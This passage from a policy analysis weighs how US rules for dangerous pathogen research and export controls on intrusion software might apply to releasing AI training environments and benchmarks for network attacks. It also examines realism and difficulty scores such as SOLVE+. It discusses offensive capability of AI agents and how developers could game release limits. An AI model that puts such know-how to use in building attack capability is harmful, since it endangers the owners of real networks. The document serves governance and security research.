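2. It weakens immunity or makes a vaccine less effective.
3. It resists treatment or evades detection.
4. It becomes more stable or spreads more easily.
5. It infects different hosts or tissues.
6. A population becomes more susceptible to it.
7. An extinct or eradicated agent exists again.

The research must involve one of these outcomes and also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that prevents the health system from working properly.

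The lead scientist must first decide whether a proposed project might meet the definition and confirm the answer in writing. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the university weigh the risks and benefits before applying for money. If the funding agency is interested, the scientist and committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. A single national board then has about 90 days to make a recommendation before the agency decides.

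Review continues after a project is funded, with the university's committee checking it at least once a year. If an experiment unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

The system depends on scientists' honesty, but the national board may audit up to 25% of the projects that scientists have declared harmless. If a university wrongly declared four projects harmless, a board auditing at that maximum rate would have about a 68% chance of auditing at least one of them (1 − 0.75⁴), though it would still have to recognise the problem.

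Much of this system did not yet exist in late 2026. Funding agencies had 90 days, until 18 October, to create the national board, but a limited search found no report that they had. They had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to universities, although another passage in the policy allows 180. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, advised institutions to keep watching for the guidance. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page says projects flagged under the 2025 order remain paused until NIH sets its own requirements.

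### What critics say about the categories

In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, ASPR, the US health department's emergency office, presents the policy as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. Lipsitch, who supports stricter controls, disagrees that it is clear. He thinks agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

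The policy's wording supports him. The government will not fund research with "a substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes, but it may fund research that "could potentially" have one if the national board finds no substantial risk. An outcome meets the "could potentially" standard if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". A project's funding may therefore depend on the difference between a substantial risk and a non-trivial one, and the policy gives no number for either.

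Other critics say the categories cover too much research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but argues that stopping such broadly defined research would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that he would prefer to invest in safe facilities and training.

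The pauses that began in 2025 give some evidence for this objection. About half of the 40 paused projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to a Chinese account of the dispute, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Some of the others study antibodies and do not directly involve a pathogen. These projects were paused under the executive order, before the new policy existed, but the policy keeps much of the order's language and leaves the pauses in place.

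Reviewers of hacking environments would face the same choice between a list and a description of outcomes. A rule that set a minimum number of machines would be easy to apply, but it would miss a small environment with an unfixed flaw. A rule that covered any environment "that could help attackers" would include that environment, but also thousands of harmless student exercises.

### How far biology is a guide to software

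The timing is worth copying because a funder can ask to see the plan for an environment before anyone builds it, when a dangerous part is easy to remove. Specific outcomes are also better triggers for review than general topics, since "hacking research" is as broad a label as "infectious disease research".

But funding conditions would bind only some of the people who build environments. Microsoft released CyberBattleSim, a team mostly at Amazon built CTF-Dojo, and AgentCyberRange came from a university in Shanghai. A condition on US research grants would not have applied to work that Microsoft or Amazon paid for themselves. The life-science policy has the same gap. It requires universities that receive federal money to report dangerous work paid for by others, but it only encourages organisations without federal money to set up similar reviews.

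The policy also leaves out most of the research that resembles software development. Scientists may use computer models to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation the government has listed as a concern. Review begins when somebody proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy mentions the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous biological projects. For now, the White House will convene a group to follow developments.

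In biology, that approach leaves reviewers one more chance to intervene, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until it is made in a laboratory, which can be inspected. Hacking has no equivalent step, so someone who downloads an environment can start training an agent in it immediately.

Reviewers in both fields have to deal with changing circumstances, but they don't have the same powers. If new circumstances make a biology project more dangerous, the scientist must stop and notify the funding agency. When a better free model makes a training environment more useful to attackers, its developers may have already finished and released it, so there is no work left to stop.

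Unlike an escaped virus, a training environment cannot spread by itself, and software companies can fix many flaws in weeks. The case for an outright ban is therefore weaker for environments than for the most dangerous biology research.

### Export controls and published code

Export control seems a better fit because it already covers some hacking tools. More than 40 countries coordinate their controls on weapons and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and in 2013 they added rules on "intrusion software". The term means software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections so that it can take or change data or make a program follow an outsider's instructions. The rules cover products that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. In 2017 the countries excluded technology that people share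 to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

Each country applies these rules through its own law. The US Commerce Department proposed a version in 2015, but security companies and researchers objected that it would obstruct ordinary defensive work. In 2021 the department adopted a narrower rule, which took effect in March 2022. An exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets people send the controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence.

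The exception doesn't cover exports to countries under the strictest US controls, such as Iran and North Korea, or to most government customers in a longer list of countries. It restricts exports to private customers in some countries, including China and Russia, but still allows vulnerability disclosure and incident response there. It also doesn't apply if exporters know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission.

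An imitation company network would probably fall outside export controls on intrusion software, because it is a target for attacks and does not create or deliver them. A trained agent that writes and runs exploits comes much closer to meeting the definition. The legal test depends on what a product is designed to do, so making the network more realistic would not change its legal status.

Publication affects whether software is controlled even more than the definition does. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, unclassified software is generally not controlled once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution, for example by posting it on an open website. There are exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make gun parts. These show that a government can keep control of published files, but the United States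 has not made such an exception for intrusion tools.

A US university that wants to send an attacking agent covered by the rule to one laboratory in China must check whether the exception applies and may need a licence. If the university posts the same agent on a public website, where anyone, including that laboratory, can download it, the controls no longer apply. Gated access could therefore, perversely, involve more legal work than anonymous downloads, because software doesn't count as published if users must promise not to pass it on.

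Export law can restrict the sale of a private hacking tool to a foreign government. But where publishing something removes it from export control, those rules set no limit on how realistic a training environment can be or how much it can help attackers.

China may take a somewhat different approach. In October 2026 its government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. It also provides simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that officials could check some technologies before their first release.

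Even so, the timing of a release would decide whether it was exempt. If the controls covered environments like AgentCyberRange, the parts already on GitHub would be exempt, but the complete networks, which only approved users can access, might not be. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

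### A committee for training environments

Several existing bodies review something close to a hacking environment. The ethics committee for USENIX's 2027 conference considers only papers submitted there. University ethics boards mainly protect people who take part in studies, and earlier research cited by Hantke and colleagues found that the boards often lack technical expertise. The companies that run approved-access programmes and the reviewers of applications for AgentCyberRange's networks assess the applicant rather than the danger of the release.

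A new committee could borrow from all of these. Researchers would declare in writing whether an environment met any of a few conditions, and only environments that did would receive a full review. Reasonable conditions would be that the environment contains an unfixed flaw, comes with working attacks on software still in use, copies an identifiable organisation's network, or raises a free model's success on unfamiliar targets by more than a stated amount. Reviewers could check the first three by inspecting the files, though they might miss flaws that nobody knows about. Checking the last would take an experiment, which would be too expensive to require for every student project.

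Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers declare 200 environments a year, 10 of them dangerous, and that the conditions flag nine of those and 10% of the harmless ones. The committee would fully review 28 environments, about a third of them dangerous. Auditing a quarter of the other 172, the maximum rate in the life-science policy, would add 43 cases and give only a 25% chance of finding the remaining dangerous one. The committee might make better use of its time by improving the conditions instead of auditing so many harmless projects.

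Software that generates environments would make it harder to count the reviews needed. Jiang and colleagues' system produced 1,148 working networks, too many for a committee to examine individually. The committee would have to review the generator and a sample of its output, then decide whether a later change to the generator required another review.

The main review would best take place just before release, with an earlier look at the plan if a funder was involved. The committee would also need a rule for unexpected discoveries, such as the ComfyUI flaw that an agent found while the Fudan team was testing its benchmark. The life-science requirement to stop and report within 24 hours would suit such a case. The team would have to pause the release of the relevant material and tell the software's developers.

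Independent members for a committee on hacking environments might be hard to find. The national life-science board is supposed to include specialists in security, law enforcement and ethics as well as biology, publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. A committee on hacking environments would similarly need people who attack systems, people who defend them and people who train agents. Many of these people work for a few AI companies. Under USENIX rules, a reviewer has a conflict of interest if they have shared an employer with one of a paper's authors in the past two years, so nobody from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could have reviewed ExploitGym.

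The committee would also have to work quickly. The national life-science board has 90 days to review an ordinary case and 30 for an urgent one. Free models improve so fast that a comparison made at the start of a 90-day review could be out of date by the end, so the committee should compare the environment with the best free model available on the day it decides.

Without a new law, the committee would depend on funders, conferences or websites to enforce its decisions. Websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face cover the most releases, since they host work regardless of who paid for it. They could require a declaration before hosting an environment and delay publication while the committee reviewed the release. A team that objected could still put the files on its own server, though fewer people would probably find them.

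## Published measures of realism

A committee that reviewed training environments would have trouble checking how much each one improves a free model. It could skip that experiment if an easier measurement predicted the result. Researchers have published several ways to describe how closely an environment resembles real systems, or to score how hard its tasks are. They developed these to build and compare tests, and none of the publications discussed here checks how well its measure predicts how much an environment helps attackers.

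### The workshop's six questions

The framework by Hicks and colleagues, published in April 2026, is the most detailed description of how a training environment can differ from reality. At their online workshop in November 2025, participants wrote answers to set questions and discussed them, and the organisers then sorted the results into themes. The organisers, most of whom work at the Alan Turing Institute, wanted to help people train and test automated defenders, including those for government networks and critical infrastructure.

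The framework divides its two gaps, virtualisation and modelling, into six parts. The table gives a typical mismatch for each.

| Part | What to compare with reality | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Virtualisation: network and machines | Layout, services and behaviour | A simulated program reacts as no real one would |
| Virtualisation: users and attackers | Ordinary work and hostile tactics | The attacker follows the same script every time |
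| Modelling: sequence | When things happen | Attacker and defender politely take turns |
| Modelling: observation | What the agent can see | The agent receives a list of compromised machines |
| Modelling: action | What the agent can do | One action stands for many different choices |
| Modelling: reward | What the agent is trained to achieve | A laptop and a vital server count the same |

Hicks and colleagues describe these parts in words, without units or a formula for combining them, so two reviewers could agree about every mismatch and still disagree about how realistic the environment is. They come closest to measurement when they recommend checking a simplified environment against real software to see whether the same actions are possible and have the same results, but they don't say how much agreement would be enough.

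The workshop's organisers advise developers to begin with a small version of the problem that keeps its essential structure and omits complexity the agent would learn nothing from. A good training environment may therefore be deliberately less realistic than its developers could make it.

### The comparison in the AgentCyberRange paper

The Fudan team compared AgentCyberRange with six earlier benchmarks to show what theirs added. Their table has two realism columns, which show whether a benchmark uses a real environment and whether it includes zero-days. Other columns cover the stages of an attack, whether the benchmark is open source, and its size. For most of these features, a symbol shows whether the benchmark supports them fully, partly or not at all.

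This would be a poor basis for a release decision, though it is a reasonable way to introduce a new benchmark. Three of the six earlier benchmarks, including ExploitGym, have no realism rating because the Fudan team thinks they don't test whole cyberattacks. ExploitGym consists of real flaws in real programs, but a reviewer who relied on this table would not learn how realistic it is.

The sizes are not comparable either, because they count different things. The 266 for Fudan's AgentCyberRange is apparently the sum of its 110 web vulnerabilities and 156 internal machines, while the 32 for UK AISI's "The Last Ones" is the number of steps in its attack. "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines, compared with AgentCyberRange's 156, of which 113 are decoys.

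The entries in the zero-day column depend on the date. If developers fixed all 18 zero-days in AgentCyberRange, its entry would eventually have to change from yes to no, even though the benchmark's files would be the same. The release would become less dangerous, although the environment would resemble a real network as closely as before.

### Scoring difficulty instead

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* presents a score for how hard it is to find and exploit the vulnerabilities in a challenge. The company wanted to be able to say, for example, that an AI model reliably solves challenges at level 3 but none at level 7, without paying people to attempt every challenge. Somebody who knows the solution answers questions about how hard the code is to analyse, how hard the vulnerability is to find, how hard the exploit is to write, and how much specialist knowledge is needed. A formula turns the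 answers into a score from 0 to 10 that stays close to the hardest of these four.

A score below 4 means a newcomer to security research could solve the challenge, and a score of 9 or more means solving it usually takes top skills. The score rates the whole challenge rather than the flaw alone, so the same flaw can score higher if the solver has no hint or if the program's protections are on. Irregular uses ranges of the score to sort its own challenges into five levels, starting with "strawman" tasks that only check whether an AI system can follow simple instructions.

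Irregular compared its scores for 16 challenges with results from a 2023 competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. The scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge and 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team solved it, with both quantities on a logarithmic scale. Those two competition results accounted for about 88% of the variation in each other. This is encouraging for a score that doesn't require a competition, but the sample is only 16 challenges from a single event, and Irregular acknowledges that different experts may score the same challenge differently.

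Designers also cannot give an environment a SOLVE score without knowing its flaws, because the score depends on how hard the flaws are to find. This limits the score's use for realistic environments such as Zero Energy, which has no planted route. Its designers could not have scored it before an agent broke in, even if SOLVE had covered whole networks.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the method from single tasks to complete attacks. It keeps the scores for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and adds four abilities: gathering information, avoiding detection, manipulating people, and planning the operation. The designer divides the attack into steps and scores each step for every ability except planning, which gets one score for the whole attack. The five scores for a step, c₁ to c₅, combine as follows:

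step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

Because of the exponentials, the hardest ability largely determines the result. If writing an exploit scores 3.0, avoiding detection scores 1.9 and the rest score 0, the step scores 3.2. Two abilities at 3.0 give 3.7. The same kind of formula combines the n steps of an attack, s₁ to sₙ, and then adds a fifth of the planning score P:

scenario score = P/5 + ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

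Irregular applied this scoring method to a ten-step exercise based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group widely linked to Russian intelligence. The hardest step scored 3.4, a level a newcomer could manage, but the whole attack scored 5.4, which requires an experienced researcher. Planning contributed 0.84 of the 5.4. The total also depends on how the designer divides the attack. Before planning is added, ten steps of 3.0 each have a combined score of 5.3, while five such steps have a combined score of 4.6.

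In an earlier preview, also called *Introducing SOLVE+*, the company warned that the single score "may be misleading" and recommended looking at the separate abilities. Two attacks with the same total might require very different skills.

Irregular developed SOLVE+ to score the private scenarios described in its *CyScenarioBench*, but it treats realism separately. The scenarios include simulated employees who may fall for a trick, recordings of meetings, and security tools that respond to the attacker. Irregular lists these features without giving them a realism score. It bases the scenarios on real incidents but accepts that they cannot fully reproduce the complexity and human behaviour of a working organisation.

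### Four environments side by side

The next table describes four of the environments discussed so far by their public attributes. It does not rank them.

| | CyberBattleSim | ExploitGym | AgentCyberRange | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Simulated | Real | Real | Real, on virtual machines |
| Origin of vulnerabilities | Invented by the scenario's designer | Known flaws, all fixed before inclusion | Web half: 56 known, 18 zero-days, 36 planted | No planted route |
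| Number of hosts | Chosen by the designer; 4 and 10 in one test | One target per task, no company network | 156 internal machines in 8 networks | Small network; no count found |
| Defences | Optional simulated defender | Standard protections that testers can switch off | Antivirus, honeypots and simulated defenders in some networks | Automatic protection on machines, secured internal traffic |
| Human responders | None | None | None | None |
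| What was released | Source code | Code and 869 of 898 tasks | Parts on GitHub; complete sets on Hugging Face, with manual review for the network half | Description and results |

An environment can be realistic in one attribute and unrealistic in another. CyberBattleSim runs no real software but can include a defender that reacts, while ExploitGym runs real software but has no active defender. To rank the four, a reviewer would have to weigh the number of machines against the presence of an active defender, and that weighting would depend on the purpose of the ranking. Ghanem explained that UK AISI moved towards varied operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools because it needed them to model the risks of AI. Someone studying how well staff resist phishing would choose different features.

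### Resemblance can miss what matters

A measure of resemblance may count details that make no difference to an attack. For example, training a defender requires simulated employees, because the defender must learn not to shut down machines over ordinary work, but an attacker who breaks in through a faulty web server may never deal with an employee. Hicks and colleagues' framework is about defenders, so a reviewer concerned about attackers would have to reassess which mismatches matter.

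Resets and automatic scoring make a training environment less realistic, but they are among its most useful features. An attacker cannot reset a real company's network after a failed attack or receive a score for each command. Hicks and colleagues note that resets can give an agent more experience of important situations.

ExploitGym shows that a very realistic environment can add little to what is already public. It would score well on any measure of realism based on the use of real software, but such a measure would not distinguish what ExploitGym added from what CyberGym had already made public.

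A rule based on real software can also miss environments that are useful for training. It would have overlooked Cyber-Zero, which trained agents on CTF puzzles with a simulated computer that was at least as useful as running the actual challenges.

Realism affects what a test can reveal. According to Zorz, the agents in Zero Energy formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. That is a good reason to test models on realistic networks, but it doesn't show that a weaker model would learn the same skills by practising on them.

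Developers could also game a numerical limit. Hicks and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start optimising for it. They apply it to an agent's rewards, but it also applies to release rules. Suppose a rule allowed free release of any environment with up to 50 machines. The Fudan team could comply by deleting all 113 decoys and keeping the 43 machines on the intended attack routes. This would remove some training value, since agents wasted many steps on machines with no weakness and might have learned to choose better, but it would leave all the vulnerable machines in place.

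### Difficulty and what an agent can learn

Difficulty and realism are separate properties. A cryptography puzzle may defeat most experts yet resemble nothing in a company network, while a real server with an obvious password is easy to break into.

Irregular nevertheless suggests using SOLVE+ to estimate uplift. The score reflects how hard a step is for a person, so a model that completes an expert-level step gives its operator expert-level ability. Uplift is then the difference between what the operator could do alone and with the model. This is a sensible way to describe how a model helps a beginner, but it leaves out the other tools available to the beginner. Suppose, with invented scores, that a beginner can manage level 3 alone and level 7 with a free model, and that a new model reaches level 8. The new model gives 5 points of uplift by Irregular's definition, but only 1 point more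 than the beginner could already get from the free model.

The estimate also concerns the model and not the environment. A difficult environment may teach an agent very little, because learning by trial and error requires some attempts to succeed and others to fail. If an agent makes eight independent attempts at a task and succeeds with probability p each time, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

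1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This comes to about 4% when p is 0.5%, 99% when p is 50%, and 8% when p is 99%. Tasks that are much too hard or much too easy leave the agent with almost nothing to compare. An environment may therefore help more as difficulty rises, up to a point that depends on the agent, and then help less.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that in tests by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, all nine models scored near the maximum on a deliberately planted flaw and zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. The genuine flaw was clearly the more realistic task, but a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. One flaw is weak evidence about genuine flaws in general, and GPT-6 Astra has since found zero-days in V8 by itself.

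### Transfer still needs a baseline

Measuring transfer comes closer to showing whether an environment helps attackers, but agents can transfer perfectly without making attacks more successful. In Nguyen's tests, an untrained program took over the running machines as reliably as the agents from the corrected simulator did. Researchers therefore also need to test what the attacker could do without the environment.

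This is expensive. Hicks and colleagues call for several independent training runs. Suppose a team trained an agent five times with an environment and five times without it, then tested each of the ten resulting agents on the 1,250 tasks needed to detect a rise from 25% to 30%. At $34.55 an attempt, the average cost of GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, the tests alone would cost about $430,000. A free model might be much cheaper to run, but few university teams could afford to do this for every release.

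The result would also hold only for the agent in the experiment. The modelling gap is easiest to see with older agents, which receive a row of numbers and pick an action from a list. A language model can read a machine's text output and type its own commands, so replacing an older agent with a language model can close much of the gap without changing any machine in the network.

A single model's scores depend on the software and budget it is given. AISI found that letting models process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million improved their performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. In the Booz Allen tests, a cheap piece of software erased the ranking of the models.

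SOLVE avoids this problem by scoring only the challenge, but as Irregular acknowledges, the same score may then mean different things for people and models. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success on individual challenges in network attack and in vulnerability research, but 52% on evasion. Part of the difference may come from the choice of challenges, but the results still suggest that a model can be far ahead of most experts in one skill and unreliable in another, so a single level of human difficulty is a weak guide to what the model can do.

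### Why a fixed level ages

UK AISI's tests show how quickly a range can become easier for AI agents, even when its number of machines and its difficulty for a human expert stay the same. On the same 32-step range, with a budget of 10 million tokens, models completed an average of 1.7 steps in August 2024 and 9.8 in February 2026. The best single run in those tests, with a larger budget, reached step 22. In April, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the range.

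A limit based on human difficulty would not have reflected any of this, or shown whether the risk of releasing the range had grown or shrunk. A better free model might have less to learn from the range, or it might succeed there often enough to start learning.

A published environment also becomes less realistic as real networks change. AISI already describes Zero Energy's lack of cloud services as unusual for a company network. Zero Energy's software will fall further behind current security updates unless somebody maintains it. Under a release rule based on realism, an environment could therefore face fewer restrictions simply because it had aged.

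Irregular also expects to revise the SOLVE and SOLVE+ scoring methods, which are both at version 0.5. A limit of 5 points would have to specify the version, or a new formula could move an unchanged environment across it.

The people who write a release rule can address some of this by comparing each environment with the best free model available at the time and by giving each approval an expiry date. A team with permission to release only the first part of an environment would then have to repeat the comparison before releasing the rest. This works only for parts that haven't been released, so the developers would have to keep the parts separate from the beginning.

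They can also use closed models to estimate what free models may soon do, since free models have been catching up within months. For example, Mythos Preview's score on ExploitGym was an early sign of how often free models might succeed there. Measuring how much free models would learn from training there is harder, because usually only the company that owns a closed model can allow it to be trained.

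Some conditions, such as a ban on unfixed flaws, can be applied without forecasting AI progress. Developers can keep such flaws in a separate package with its own release date, so that a decision about one flaw doesn't delay the release of the whole network.
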